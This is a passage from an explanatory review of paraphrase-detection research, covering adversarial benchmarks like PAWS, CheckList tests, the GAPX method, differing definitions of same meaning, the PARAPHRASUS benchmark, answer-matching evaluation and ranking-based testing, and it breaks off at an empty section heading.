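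Tu and colleagues trace the failure to a shortage of counterexamples. Among QQP's 364,000 training pairs, they found only 247 negatives whose questions have the same words. They trained BERT on QQP and natural language inference data, and it scored 45.9% on PAWS. When they removed 228 of the counterexamples from the training data, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed the same number of random pairs. So BERT learns from rare counterexamples, but it takes many of them to do well on PAWS. Models trained directly on PAWS pairs struggled to reach about 90% accuracy even with all 12,000.

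In *RuPAWS*, Martynov, Krotova and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in Russian. They translated PAWS pairs by machine, filtered out poor translations, and kept 8,814 pairs on which two native speakers agreed. They then tested RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, after training it on pairs of news headlines from the ParaPhraser dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | ParaPhraser | RuPAWS, after training on ParaPhraser | RuPAWS, after training on both |
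|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 62.5 | 35.0 | 46.3 |
| BiLSTM | 74.3 | 40.1 | 63.5 |
| RuBERT | 85.0 | 39.1 | 79.0 |

In Martynov and colleagues' test set, 932 of the 1,673 pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that always answered no would score 55.7%. RuBERT trained only on headlines gave a probability of 0.97 that a question about cheap flights from Amsterdam to Jakarta meant the same as one about flights from Jakarta to Amsterdam. After training on RuPAWS pairs as well, it gave 0.08.

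The failure isn't limited to QQP, since it also occurred with training data in another language and of another type. But ParaPhraser, like QQP, has few negatives with high overlap. Only 6% of its negatives share more than half of their words and phrases, compared with 47% in RuPAWS. Because the Russian test pairs are translations of PAWS, the experiment can't show how often such pairs occur in ordinary Russian.

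Many newer models have the same weakness. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 bi-encoders on 900 English pairs from a multilingual edition of PAWS, selected so that positives and negatives had the same word overlap. Without further training, most had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best reached 0.70. Deng also tested six cross-encoders designed to re-sort search results. Three from the BGE family scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the other three scored between 0.55 and 0.64. Deng explains that the three low-scoring models measure how relevant a passage is to a query, rather than whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model that reads both sentences together therefore also needs to have learned to compare their meanings.

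### Testing one behaviour at a time

PAWS tests mainly for one weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader method called CheckList, adapted from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events, and writes separate tests for each.

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, usually made by filling a template with names and words. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typo. A directional test makes a change that should affect it in a known way. For example, changing "Donald Trump" to "John Green" in only one of two duplicate questions means they are no longer duplicates.

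Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on BERT and RoBERTa after training both on QQP, where they scored 91.1% and 91.3%. Each row below gives one example from a set built on the same template.

| Example pair | Same meaning? | BERT wrong (%) | RoBERTa wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" / "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" | No | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| "How can I become more vocal?" / "How can I become more outspoken?" | Yes | 22.8 | 39.2 |
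| What someone's life was like before becoming an agent / after becoming one | No | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Yes | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | No | 71.4 | 100.0 |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Yes | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | No | 97.4 | 100.0 |

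The before-and-after test separates the models completely, although their QQP scores differ by only 0.2 points. In one of the other two types of test, a typo changed BERT's answer on 18.2% of pairs and RoBERTa's on 12.0%. In the other, the tester changed a name in only one question, and BERT still labeled the pair a duplicate 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

These results also complicate the usual explanation of the PAWS failure, that the models just compare words. A model that accepted every pair with the same words would be right about Nicole and Heather and wrong about Sean and Ethan, but RoBERTa was wrong on every pair in both sets. Its errors in the last two rows are consistent with accepting pairs whose names come in the same order and rejecting the rest. Word overlap is probably one of several cues the models use, and which cue determines the answer seems to depend on the type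 of sentence.

The failure rates do not estimate how often the models would fail in use, because the table comes from a published selection of tests, the templates produce many near-identical sentences, and Ribeiro and colleagues decided what the right answers were. They present CheckList as a supplement to benchmarks. In practice, it is mainly useful for finding faults quickly. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test the BERT model. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tool found 6.2.

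### Why unfamiliar negatives are harder

Testers can write CheckList tests only for weaknesses they have thought of. Testing on a dataset from another source can reveal other weaknesses, because its pairs differ from the training pairs in many ways at once. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later given is called distribution shift.

In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that negative pairs (non-paraphrases) cause most of the loss in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Two sentences can differ in meaning in many ways, and each dataset covers only a few of them. Negatives in QQP are often questions on similar topics, those in PAWS mostly have swapped words, and those in a machine-translation dataset they also used are poor translations. A model that learns to spot one kind of negative may have learned little about the others.

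To test this, they trained two separate models. The positive model saw only paraphrases and learned to predict the second sentence of a pair, word by word, from the first. The negative model learned the same from non-paraphrases only. For sentences s₁ and s₂, with Y = 1 for a paraphrase and Y = 0 otherwise, Bayes' rule gives

log P(Y = 1 | s₁, s₂) − log P(Y = 0 | s₁, s₂) = log P(s₂ | s₁, Y = 1) − log P(s₂ | s₁, Y = 0) + constant

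if the first sentence alone gives no information about the label. The first term on the right comes from the positive model and the second from the negative model. The combined system accepts the pair if the positive model finds the second sentence at least as likely as the negative model does.

Because the two models are separate, Zhou and colleagues could test their method without the negative one. They used QQP, PAWS, a set of tweets and the machine translations, and chose seven combinations in which the training and test data differed more than samples of one dataset normally do. The table gives averages over these seven and over five combinations with little or no shift. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for paraphrases and the F1 for non-paraphrases. BART is the general language model from which they built their own models. For this comparison, it was trained on positives and negatives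 together in the usual way.

| Macro F1 / accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar data | Familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 56.2 / 59.8 | 79.7 / 80.0 |
| Positive and negative models | 52.9 / 55.6 | 75.6 / 76.2 |
| Positive model only | 69.7 / 71.3 | 60.4 / 70.4 |
| GAPX | 67.7 / 68.2 | 78.1 / 78.5 |

Dropping the negative model raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by nearly 16 points and lowered it on familiar data by about 6. That is good evidence for their argument, because nothing else about the models' training changed. It also means that when a benchmark draws its training and test pairs from one source, a model scores higher for learning what transfers worst.

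A deployed system doesn't know in advance which pairs are unfamiliar, so GAPX needs a way to detect them. A third model learns to predict each word of the training pairs, positive and negative alike. Its perplexity on a new pair of n words, w₁ to wₙ, measures how poorly it predicts them:

PP = (1/P(w₁) × 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × … × 1/P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁))^(1/n)

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. GAPX compares the result with the perplexities of pairs held back from the training dataset. Let λ be the estimated share of those familiar pairs with a lower perplexity than the new one. If λ is below 0.9, the pair looks ordinary and RoBERTa, trained in the usual way on positives and negatives, makes the decision. Otherwise GAPX uses the score

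S = log P(s₂ | s₁, Y = 1) − (1 − λ) log P(s₂ | s₁, Y = 0) − λC

and accepts the pair if S is at least 0. As λ approaches 1, a fixed constant C replaces the negative model.

Over the seven unfamiliar combinations, GAPX beat BART, the best of the standard models, by 11.5 points in macro F1 and 8.4 points in accuracy. In some of these combinations, models trained on PAWS were tested on ordinary pairs, which they also handle badly. At 68% accuracy, nearly one decision in three is still wrong.

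GAPX did worst when trained on QQP and tested on PAWS, where it scored 54.3%, about the same as a program that always answers no. It scored 69.5% without the option of handing pairs over to RoBERTa. Since RoBERTa decides only when λ is below 0.9, many PAWS pairs must have scored as ordinary on the perplexity test. This is plausible because they consist of common words in grammatical sentences. A test for unusual input is poor at detecting pairs that are unusual only in how their two sentences relate.

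### Does it matter if such pairs are rare?

Failing on PAWS may matter little in use if few real sentence pairs look like those in it. About 200 of QQP's 404,290 pairs, or one in 2,000, are negatives with exactly the same words, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose 0.05 points of accuracy. Tu and colleagues warn that semi-manually built test sets often cover only one type of distribution shift, so the results may not carry over to others. PAWS is also of limited help in choosing between models whose only paraphrase training data is QQP. *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found all its pre-trained models equally vulnerable, and suggests that the test does not separate them well.

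The usual defense of adversarial pairs is that they show what a model relies on. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) explains that a model relying heavily on word overlap will label every PAWS pair made from Quora questions a paraphrase. BERT nearly did so, and its 90% accuracy on QQP did not reveal this. A developer who knows that a model relies on word overlap can work out where it is likely to fail before users do.

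Accuracy on PAWS can show the failure rate on one kind of pair, so it can't serve as an estimate of accuracy in use. To work out how many errors such pairs will add, the developer has to multiply that failure rate by how often they occur. BERT accepted 89% of the PAWS negatives as paraphrases. If one decision in 2,000 involves such a pair, that adds one wrong match in about 2,250 decisions. If one in 20 does, it adds more than four in every 100.

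QQP's rate of one in 2,000 is also a poor guide to systems that search. These systems compare a query with the most similar stored texts, so a stored sentence with the same words in a different order will probably be among the first candidates. Deng tested this with two simulated collections of stored questions and a standard bi-encoder that returned the closest entry. With ordinary Quora questions, the right entry came first for 86% of queries. In the second collection, made up of PAWS sentences, some entries had a reworded twin with a different meaning. When the right entry had such a twin in the store, it came first only 47% of the time, about as often as if the system had picked one of the two at random. In a further 300 cases the store held only the wrong twin, and the system confidently returned an answer 99% of the time. Using a language model that read the query and each candidate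 together raised the 47% to 83%. Deng deliberately filled the second collection with twins, so these rates apply when twins are present and don't measure how common they are.

Pairs that use the same words in a different order to mean different things are bound to be common in some uses. People ask about flights in both directions between the same two cities, and about converting dollars to euros or the reverse. Questions about who sued, bought or beat whom also change meaning when the names are swapped, as do instructions about what to do before or after something else. A semantic cache could mistake one such query for the other and return the answer to the opposite question. The same mistake is less serious for a plagiarism checker, since a passage that reuses someone's words in a new order is worth checking even if its meaning has changed. On a general question site, most difficult negatives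 are probably of another type, like the questions about Marathi and Kannada literature for the same exam. PAWS provides little evidence about how a model handles those, so a developer would need separate tests for them.

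## What counts as the same meaning

Every score so far depends on what the people who labelled the data meant by "the same meaning". Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, found no universally agreed definition of a paraphrase. The definitions in use range from conveying the same meaning in different words to "talking about the same situation in a different way". A pair of sentences can meet one definition and fail another, so a model can reproduce a benchmark's labels and still make the wrong decisions in a system that needs a stricter or looser standard.

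### Same meaning, same intent and same answer

Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, distinguish strict paraphrases, which mean exactly the same thing, from "quasi-paraphrases", which mean approximately the same thing in different words. They accept "The school said that their buses cram in 40 students each" as a quasi-paraphrase of "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each", although "cram in" sounds like a complaint. They also accept "The school is saying that their buses might accommodate 40 students each".

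Bhagat and Hovy's "What Is a Paraphrase?" lists 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases. Some preserve the meaning almost perfectly, such as turning "Pat loves Chris" into "Chris is loved by Pat". Others change the facts, such as replacing an event with its possible future effect, which turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube". Treating those two sentences as equivalent might be good enough for a program that groups news stories by subject, but it would be a serious error in one that checks facts.

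Bhagat and Hovy applied each kind of change to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of the synonym substitutions, 70% of the changes that replaced an event with its possible future effect, and 30% of the swaps between a device and its operator, as in "the pilot took off" and "the plane took off". In a sample of 30 pairs from MRPC, 32% of the changes required outside knowledge, such as knowing that "the government" meant Bush, compared with 6% in 30 pairs from a corpus of alternative translations. The samples are small, but the wide gap suggests that the two corpora contain different kinds of paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy conclude that the usefulness of a paraphrase probably depends on the application.

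Quora wanted duplicate questions to share a page, so its release note, reposted by Baselight, calls two questions duplicates if "the intent behind both is identical". The labels don't always follow from the literal meaning. In the copy of QQP on Hugging Face, "If Trump were elected, would he pardon Edward Snowden?" is labeled a duplicate of "What is Trump's take on Edward Snowden?" One page might satisfy both readers, but the first question is about a specific act and the second is about an opinion. Two questions about technology recruiters in the San Diego area are labeled as not duplicates, perhaps because Orange County appears only in one and executives only in the other.

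A third standard is whether two texts give the same correct answer. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, used it to grade systems that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. By their definition, a new answer can replace a reference answer if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage:

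1. It contains at least the same relevant information.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" in answer to "Which type of teachers are retiring the most?", even though the two phrases mean different things by themselves. But "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain" as a description of the weather in Southern California.

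Graders often use a word-overlap version of F1, which combines the share of the new answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the new answer. "Rain" gets 0.67 by this measure. "P is not equal to NP" gets 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", although it is a different claim and the wrong answer. Counting only exact matches is too strict. Bulian and colleagues' raters judged that 55% of the answers that didn't exactly match the reference were equivalent to it.

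### Identical sentences and one-way matches

Whether a sentence is a paraphrase of itself also depends on the definition. Bhagat and Hovy require different wording, so under their definition it is not. Chen and colleagues count identical sentences as paraphrases because they want to test whether a model understands meaning. If identical sentences didn't count, they point out, a trivial edit would turn a non-paraphrase into a perfect paraphrase.

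A semantic cache should count an exact copy of a query as a paraphrase, because the repeated query should get the saved answer. A program that collects alternative wordings to train a chatbot has no use for copies. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested a network that rejected about one in ten exact copies of QQP questions. Those rejections would have been errors in a cache but not in the chatbot program. Chen and colleagues note that a simple equality check can find exact copies anyway.

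Whether a paraphrase holds in both directions matters more in practice. Chen and colleagues assume that it does, but they acknowledge that many applications don't need this. Someone searching for a question may be happy with a broader one that contains it. Wahle gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are nearly interchangeable if the listener knows which dog the speaker means. But replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in "I dislike chihuahuas" changes the meaning, because the speaker may still like other dogs.

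A semantic cache needs a match in only one direction. A saved answer about the advantages and disadvantages of heat pumps also works for someone who asks only about the disadvantages, but a saved answer about only the disadvantages is incomplete for someone who asks about both. A site that merges two question pages needs a match in both directions, because each group of readers will see answers written for the other.

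Bulian and colleagues' definition also makes the grade depend on which answer is the reference. Asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, a system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". The raters accepted this in place of the reference, "HIV/AIDS", because it added something useful. If the longer answer had been the reference, the shorter one would have left out relevant information.

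Sorting texts into separate groups by meaning is more demanding. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) bases its groups on an equivalence relation, which requires, among other things, that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Approximate sameness does not meet this requirement. Bhagat and Hovy accept "at least 23" soldiers and "about 25" as a quasi-paraphrase, and a chain of such steps could put reports of 23 and 40 deaths in the same group.

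### How far people agree

Even with a definition in front of them, people disagree about individual pairs. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

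Michail, Clematide and Opitz (*PARAPHRASUS*, 2024) asked a semantics researcher and a student to label 338 pairs that earlier raters had found very similar. The two agreed on 83% of the pairs and disagreed on 56. If each had answered yes at random to a third of the pairs, they would have agreed on 56%. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.63, which matches the reported value. They settled 43 of the disagreements by discussion and labelled the other 13 as not paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they don't.

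Bhagat and Hovy's annotators reached a similar kappa of 0.66. Bulian and colleagues report 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, but their task was probably easier because the answers were short and the raters could see the question and the passage. They also found that the instructions mattered. When they simply asked whether the second answer could replace the first, raters were often confused about the details. They had more success with a longer question that spelled out what information the second answer could add or leave out, and they avoided the word "equivalent" because people interpret it differently.

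### Ten datasets and one score

Michail and colleagues began their study after noticing that large language models did little better than guessing on PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in seven languages, while smaller models trained on PAWS did far better. But on pairs that people had rated for similarity, the language models gave more sensible answers, and the trained models accepted as paraphrases many pairs with clearly different meanings. To compare models more broadly, they combined ten datasets into a benchmark called PARAPHRASUS, with three challenges. In the table, a false positive is a negative pair that the model accepts, and a false negative is a positive pair that it rejects.

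| Challenge | Dataset | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | PAWS-X | 14,000 | Positives and negatives with similar words |
| Classify | MRPC | 1,730 | Positives and negatives from news |
| Classify | STS-H | 338 | The very similar pairs labelled by the researcher and the student |
| Avoid false positives | SNLI | 6,632 | Pairs in which one sentence contradicts the other or doesn't follow from it |
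| Avoid false positives | ANLI | 798 | The same, from a deliberately difficult dataset |
| Avoid false positives | XNLI | 16,700 | The same, in five languages |
| Avoid false positives | STS | 706 | Pairs rated 3 or lower for similarity, where 5 means equivalent |
| Avoid false positives | SICK | 2,305 | Pairs rated 3 or lower for relatedness |
| Avoid false negatives | TRUE | 167 | Equivalent sentences from an annotation manual |
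| Avoid false negatives | SIMP | 600 | The same content written for different reading levels |

The manual behind TRUE teaches annotators to draw the same diagram for sentences with the same meaning. If it lists n sentences for one diagram, they form n(n − 1)/2 positive pairs. One pair is "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and a version that uses "desire" as a noun and puts "believe" in the passive. SIMP is more varied but less reliable, because simplifying a sentence can also remove part of its content. In the three inference datasets, the first sentence is usually longer than the second, so Michail and colleagues also included each pair in reverse order.

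The error on each dataset is the percentage of wrong answers. The final score averages the errors within each challenge and then averages the three results. With e₁ to e₁₀ for the datasets in the order of the table, that is

Err = (1/3) × [(e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3 + (e₄ + e₅ + e₆ + e₇ + e₈)/5 + (e₉ + e₁₀)/2]

A program that always answers no has an overall error of about 49%, and one that always answers yes has about 51%.

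Michail and colleagues tested two models. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, on the English PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. They used Llama 3 8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, without extra training. For each pair, they asked Llama "Are the following sentences paraphrases?" or replaced "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content".

| Error (%) | XLM-R trained on PAWS | Llama 3, "paraphrases" | Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | Llama 3, "expressing the same content" |
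|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 15.2 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| STS-H | 54.1 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| MRPC | 33.4 | 23.6 | 45.9 | 37.5 |
| STS (false positives) | 46.6 | 12.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| False positives, average of five | 30.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| False negatives, average of two | 18.3 | 11.8 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

On PAWS-X, XLM-R's error rate is almost 30 points lower than Llama 3's with the simplest question. Llama 3's 44.7% is no better than always answering no, which would be wrong on 44% of the pairs. But XLM-R accepted nearly half of the STS pairs as paraphrases, though people had rated all of them as different in meaning, and its overall error rate is higher than Llama 3's. A developer who chose between them by PAWS-X alone would probably pick the model that does worse on ordinary text.

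The STS-H results are poor for every version. Only 109 of its 338 pairs are positive, so always answering no would give an error of 32%, and every model had a higher error than that. After correcting for chance, XLM-R's agreement with either annotator was close to zero.

### What one phrase in a prompt can change

On the same sentences, replacing "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent" cut Llama 3's false positives from 9.3% to 1.2% and raised its false negatives from 11.8% to 41.0%, so the new phrase mainly made the model stricter.

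Changing "paraphrases" to "semantically equivalent" in the prompt reduced error from 56.2% to 37.6% on STS-H but increased it from 23.6% to 45.9% on MRPC. This is probably because the annotators applied different standards. For MRPC, Dolan and Brockett's judges accepted news sentences that differed in some details, while for STS-H, Michail and colleagues' annotators rejected two-thirds of a set of very similar pairs. Someone tuning the prompt would therefore choose a different wording depending on which dataset they used.

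Examples in the prompt also made the model stricter. Michail and colleagues added two positive and two negative pairs from PAWS to the "paraphrases" question. Error on PAWS-X fell from 44.7% to 39.0% and false positives fell to 2.1%, but false negatives rose to 31.6%. Overall error went up from 20.9% to 24.2%.

The overall score can't settle which prompt is best for a particular system, because its equal weights don't correspond to any particular use. Suppose that a share b of the pairs a system meets are positive, and that its error rates match the averages in the table. The percentage of wrong decisions would then be

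"paraphrases": 11.8b + 9.3(1 − b)

"semantically equivalent": 41.0b + 1.2(1 − b)

If half of the pairs are positive, the first prompt gives the wrong answer on 10.6% of all pairs and the second on 21.1%. If one in ten is positive, the error rates are 9.6% and 5.2%, so the second prompt is better. The error rates are equal when about 22% of the pairs are positive. This calculation also assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful, which is rarely true.

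The weights also give small datasets a lot of influence. TRUE has 167 pairs and makes up a sixth of the final score, while XNLI has 16,700 and makes up a fifteenth. One mistake on TRUE therefore counts as much as 250 on XNLI.

### Why training on PAWS transferred badly

Michail and colleagues tested two explanations for XLM-R's poor results outside PAWS-X. One was that PAWS contains only difficult negatives, so the model never learned to recognize ordinary ones. To check this, they made some of the negative training pairs easy by replacing one sentence in each with a random sentence, then retrained the model.

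| Error (%) | Original negatives | 25% easy | 50% easy | 75% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 15.2 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| False positives, average of five | 30.0 | 27.0 | 38.1 | 69.1 |
| False negatives, average of two | 18.3 | 18.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 36.8 |

A small number of easy negatives may have helped, but the overall gain was only 1.2 points, and Michail and colleagues had seen considerable variation between training runs, which is why they averaged several. With 75% easy negatives, the model accepted 85.3% of the STS pairs. It had probably learned that most negatives are about unrelated subjects, so it accepted almost any two sentences on the same topic. Its error on PAWS-X rose by less than three points, so anyone looking only at that score would have missed most of the decline in performance.

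The other explanation was that the PAWS labels were at fault. To test this, Michail and colleagues used Llama 3 to relabel the training pairs and trained XLM-R on the new labels. Overall error rose from 27.5% to 46.4% with labels from the "paraphrases" prompt, which marked 79% of the pairs as positive, compared with 44% in the original labels. Labels from the other two prompts gave errors of 39.5% and 36.6%. Even when a pair counted as positive only if it was labelled positive under all three prompts, the error was 34.3%.

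These results suggest that most of the original labels are better than Llama 3's replacements. But Llama 3 was a poor judge of such pairs, so the results don't show that the originals are right for every purpose. Michail and colleagues found some doubtful labels. One negative pair is "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902". Llama 3 labelled this pair a paraphrase with all three prompts, perhaps because it treated the second sentence as a clumsy version of the first. Read literally, the second sentence makes the type of gun the owner of the inventory. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment fully explains why the training transferred so badly.

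Llama 3 made some of its errors on very simple pairs. With all three prompts, it rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl". It also accepted a pair in which one sentence says that the coming threat was not from sleeper cells and the other calls sleeper cells the only significant threat.

### Newer models

The PARAPHRASUS error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Michail and colleagues tested only one language model, which was small even in 2024 and was compressed to four bits per parameter. Larger models have since done much better at similar tasks. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026), GPT-4 was right 98% of the time when judging whether computer-written sentences were paraphrases of what people had actually said, compared with 85% for a model trained on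 natural language inference. Both figures come from 400 examples that the researchers labelled by hand. The sentences were fairly short and not designed to mislead, so the 98% doesn't carry over to pairs like those in PAWS.

Bi-encoders remain weak at distinguishing sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) compared two widely used ones, MiniLM and sentence-T5, on MRPC and the Wikipedia part of PAWS. Their AUCs were 0.75 and 0.82 on MRPC, but only 0.64 and 0.67 on PAWS. In one pair, Renzo Furlan beat Thomas Johansson in a tennis final in the first sentence and lost to him in the second, yet the models gave the pair similarities of 0.94 and 0.99.

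The paper proposes a method that also compares who did what to whom. It raised the AUC on PAWS to 0.80 but scored only 0.67 on MRPC, below both bi-encoders, even though the researchers chose its best setting separately for each dataset. A much simpler measure, based on the longest sequence of words two sentences share in the same order, scored slightly higher on PAWS, at 0.81. Choosing a method by its PAWS score would again give worse results on the news sentences in MRPC.

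Researchers still test new models on PAWS-X. *BidirLM* (2026) uses it and describes the task as determining whether two sentences convey "the exact same meaning". That standard is much stricter than those behind QQP and MRPC, so scores on the three datasets don't measure the same ability.

### Grading answers by meaning

Same-meaning judgments also affect how researchers evaluate language models in general. Many tests of knowledge are multiple-choice because that format is easy to grade, but models can exploit the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

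They propose letting the tested model answer freely and having a second model, which is also given the question, decide whether that answer matches a reference answer. They tested this on difficult maths problems whose answers software can verify, and measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| Grading method | Agreement with verified results (π) |
|---|---|
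| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with a reference answer than the 671-billion-parameter model did without one. Multiple choice agreed poorly mostly because the tested model often picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options.

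Maths answers are easier to compare than sentences, so Chandak and colleagues also graded answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models that compared answers with a reference agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Changing the method changed the rankings of several models and lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by more than 20 points.

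Llama 3's trouble with PARAPHRASUS doesn't contradict these findings. A judge comparing two isolated sentences has to decide which differences matter, but a question with one correct answer already settles that. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, which removed more than half of the original set. The high agreement therefore doesn't cover questions with several correct answers. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

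Stronger graders can still disagree about whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether free-form answers to news questions meant the same as the correct answer. Their disagreements were concentrated in Russian and French answers that relied heavily on paraphrase, and in answers that surrounded the main point with a longer explanation.

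### Measuring uncertainty by grouping answers

Researchers also use same-meaning judgments to estimate how uncertain a language model is. They ask it the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the uncertainty is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all ten answers to a question mean Paris, there is one group and H is 0. If five mean Paris and five mean Madrid, H is 1. These values are reliable only if the program groups the answers correctly. If it separates "It is Paris." from "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", it can report an uncertainty of 1 for a model that gave the same answer every time. Grouping Paris with Madrid would give an uncertainty of 0 even if the model was only guessing.

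Both errors occur in practice. One common method, described in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), groups two answers only if a natural language inference model judges that each follows from the other. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested inference models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths and found an average similarity of only 0.29, although the answers agreed. They also changed only the key fact in correct answers, and a general-purpose bi-encoder gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91 because it compared their topic and wording, which were almost identical.

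Hoche and colleagues trained a bi-encoder for this decision. It reads each answer together with the question. They sampled many answers from a language model and used another model to mark them as right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question formed a positive pair, and a right and a wrong answer formed a negative one. The negatives were therefore about the same topic as the positives and often had similar wording, so the bi-encoder had to learn which part of an answer mattered.

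They then used this model in four existing methods for estimating uncertainty, without changing how those methods combined the comparisons. Results improved in 120 of 126 tests. The best version averaged an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Much of the error had therefore come from using a model trained for a different kind of sameness.

The training rule has its own drawback because it treats all right answers to a question as equivalent. That works for "What is the capital of France?", but for "Which city in France should I visit?" it would teach the model that Paris and Lyon are the same answer.

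## Judging single pairs versus finding the best match

A benchmark that defines sameness correctly may still test a different task from the one a deployed system performs. Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that most applications search a collection for the best match to a query, while QQP, MRPC and similar datasets test yes-or-no judgments about single pairs. They add that in a search, ranking the candidates correctly usually matters more than the yes-or-no judgment on any one of them.

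### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise methods

Suppose someone asks "How do I learn to program?" and a site has three stored questions. Two models give each stored question a score from 0 to 1 and accept it if the score is above 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Stored question | Paraphrase? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the best way to learn coding?" | Yes | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| "How do I program a remote control?" | No | 0.30 | 0.95 |
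| "How do I learn to swim?" | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model 1 rejects all three questions and Model 2 accepts the first two, so each classifies two of the three correctly. Model 2 has the higher F1, 0.67 versus 0. But if the site returns the highest-scoring question, the user gets the question about coding with Model 1 and the one about remote controls with Model 2.

Search engine researchers distinguish three ways to train or test a model for this job. A pointwise method takes one query and one candidate at a time and checks whether the model's answer matches the label. Accuracy and F1 on QQP are pointwise measures.

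A pairwise method takes a query and two candidates and checks which one the model puts higher. Model 2 would fail on the first two questions in the table, whatever the threshold. (The name is confusing, because pairwise here refers to a pair of candidates, while paraphrase benchmarks consist of pairs of sentences.)

A listwise method takes the query and all its candidates together. One version treats each candidate's share of the total score as the probability that it comes first. Model 1 gives the right question 0.45/0.80, or 56%, and Model 2 gives it 0.80/1.80, or 44%. Training raises the right question's share. Chen and colleagues consider listwise methods the closest to real ranking, because the other two ignore that many candidates compete for the same query.

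Language models can now rank a list without special training. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), three models each received a query and eight documents in one prompt and returned a complete ranking. The researchers shuffled the documents first because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

A model trained on yes-or-no labels can still be tested on ranking by sorting its scores and checking where the right candidate lands. The example above is therefore an argument against pointwise testing, but it doesn't show whether pointwise training also produces worse rankings.

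### Swapped and identical sentences

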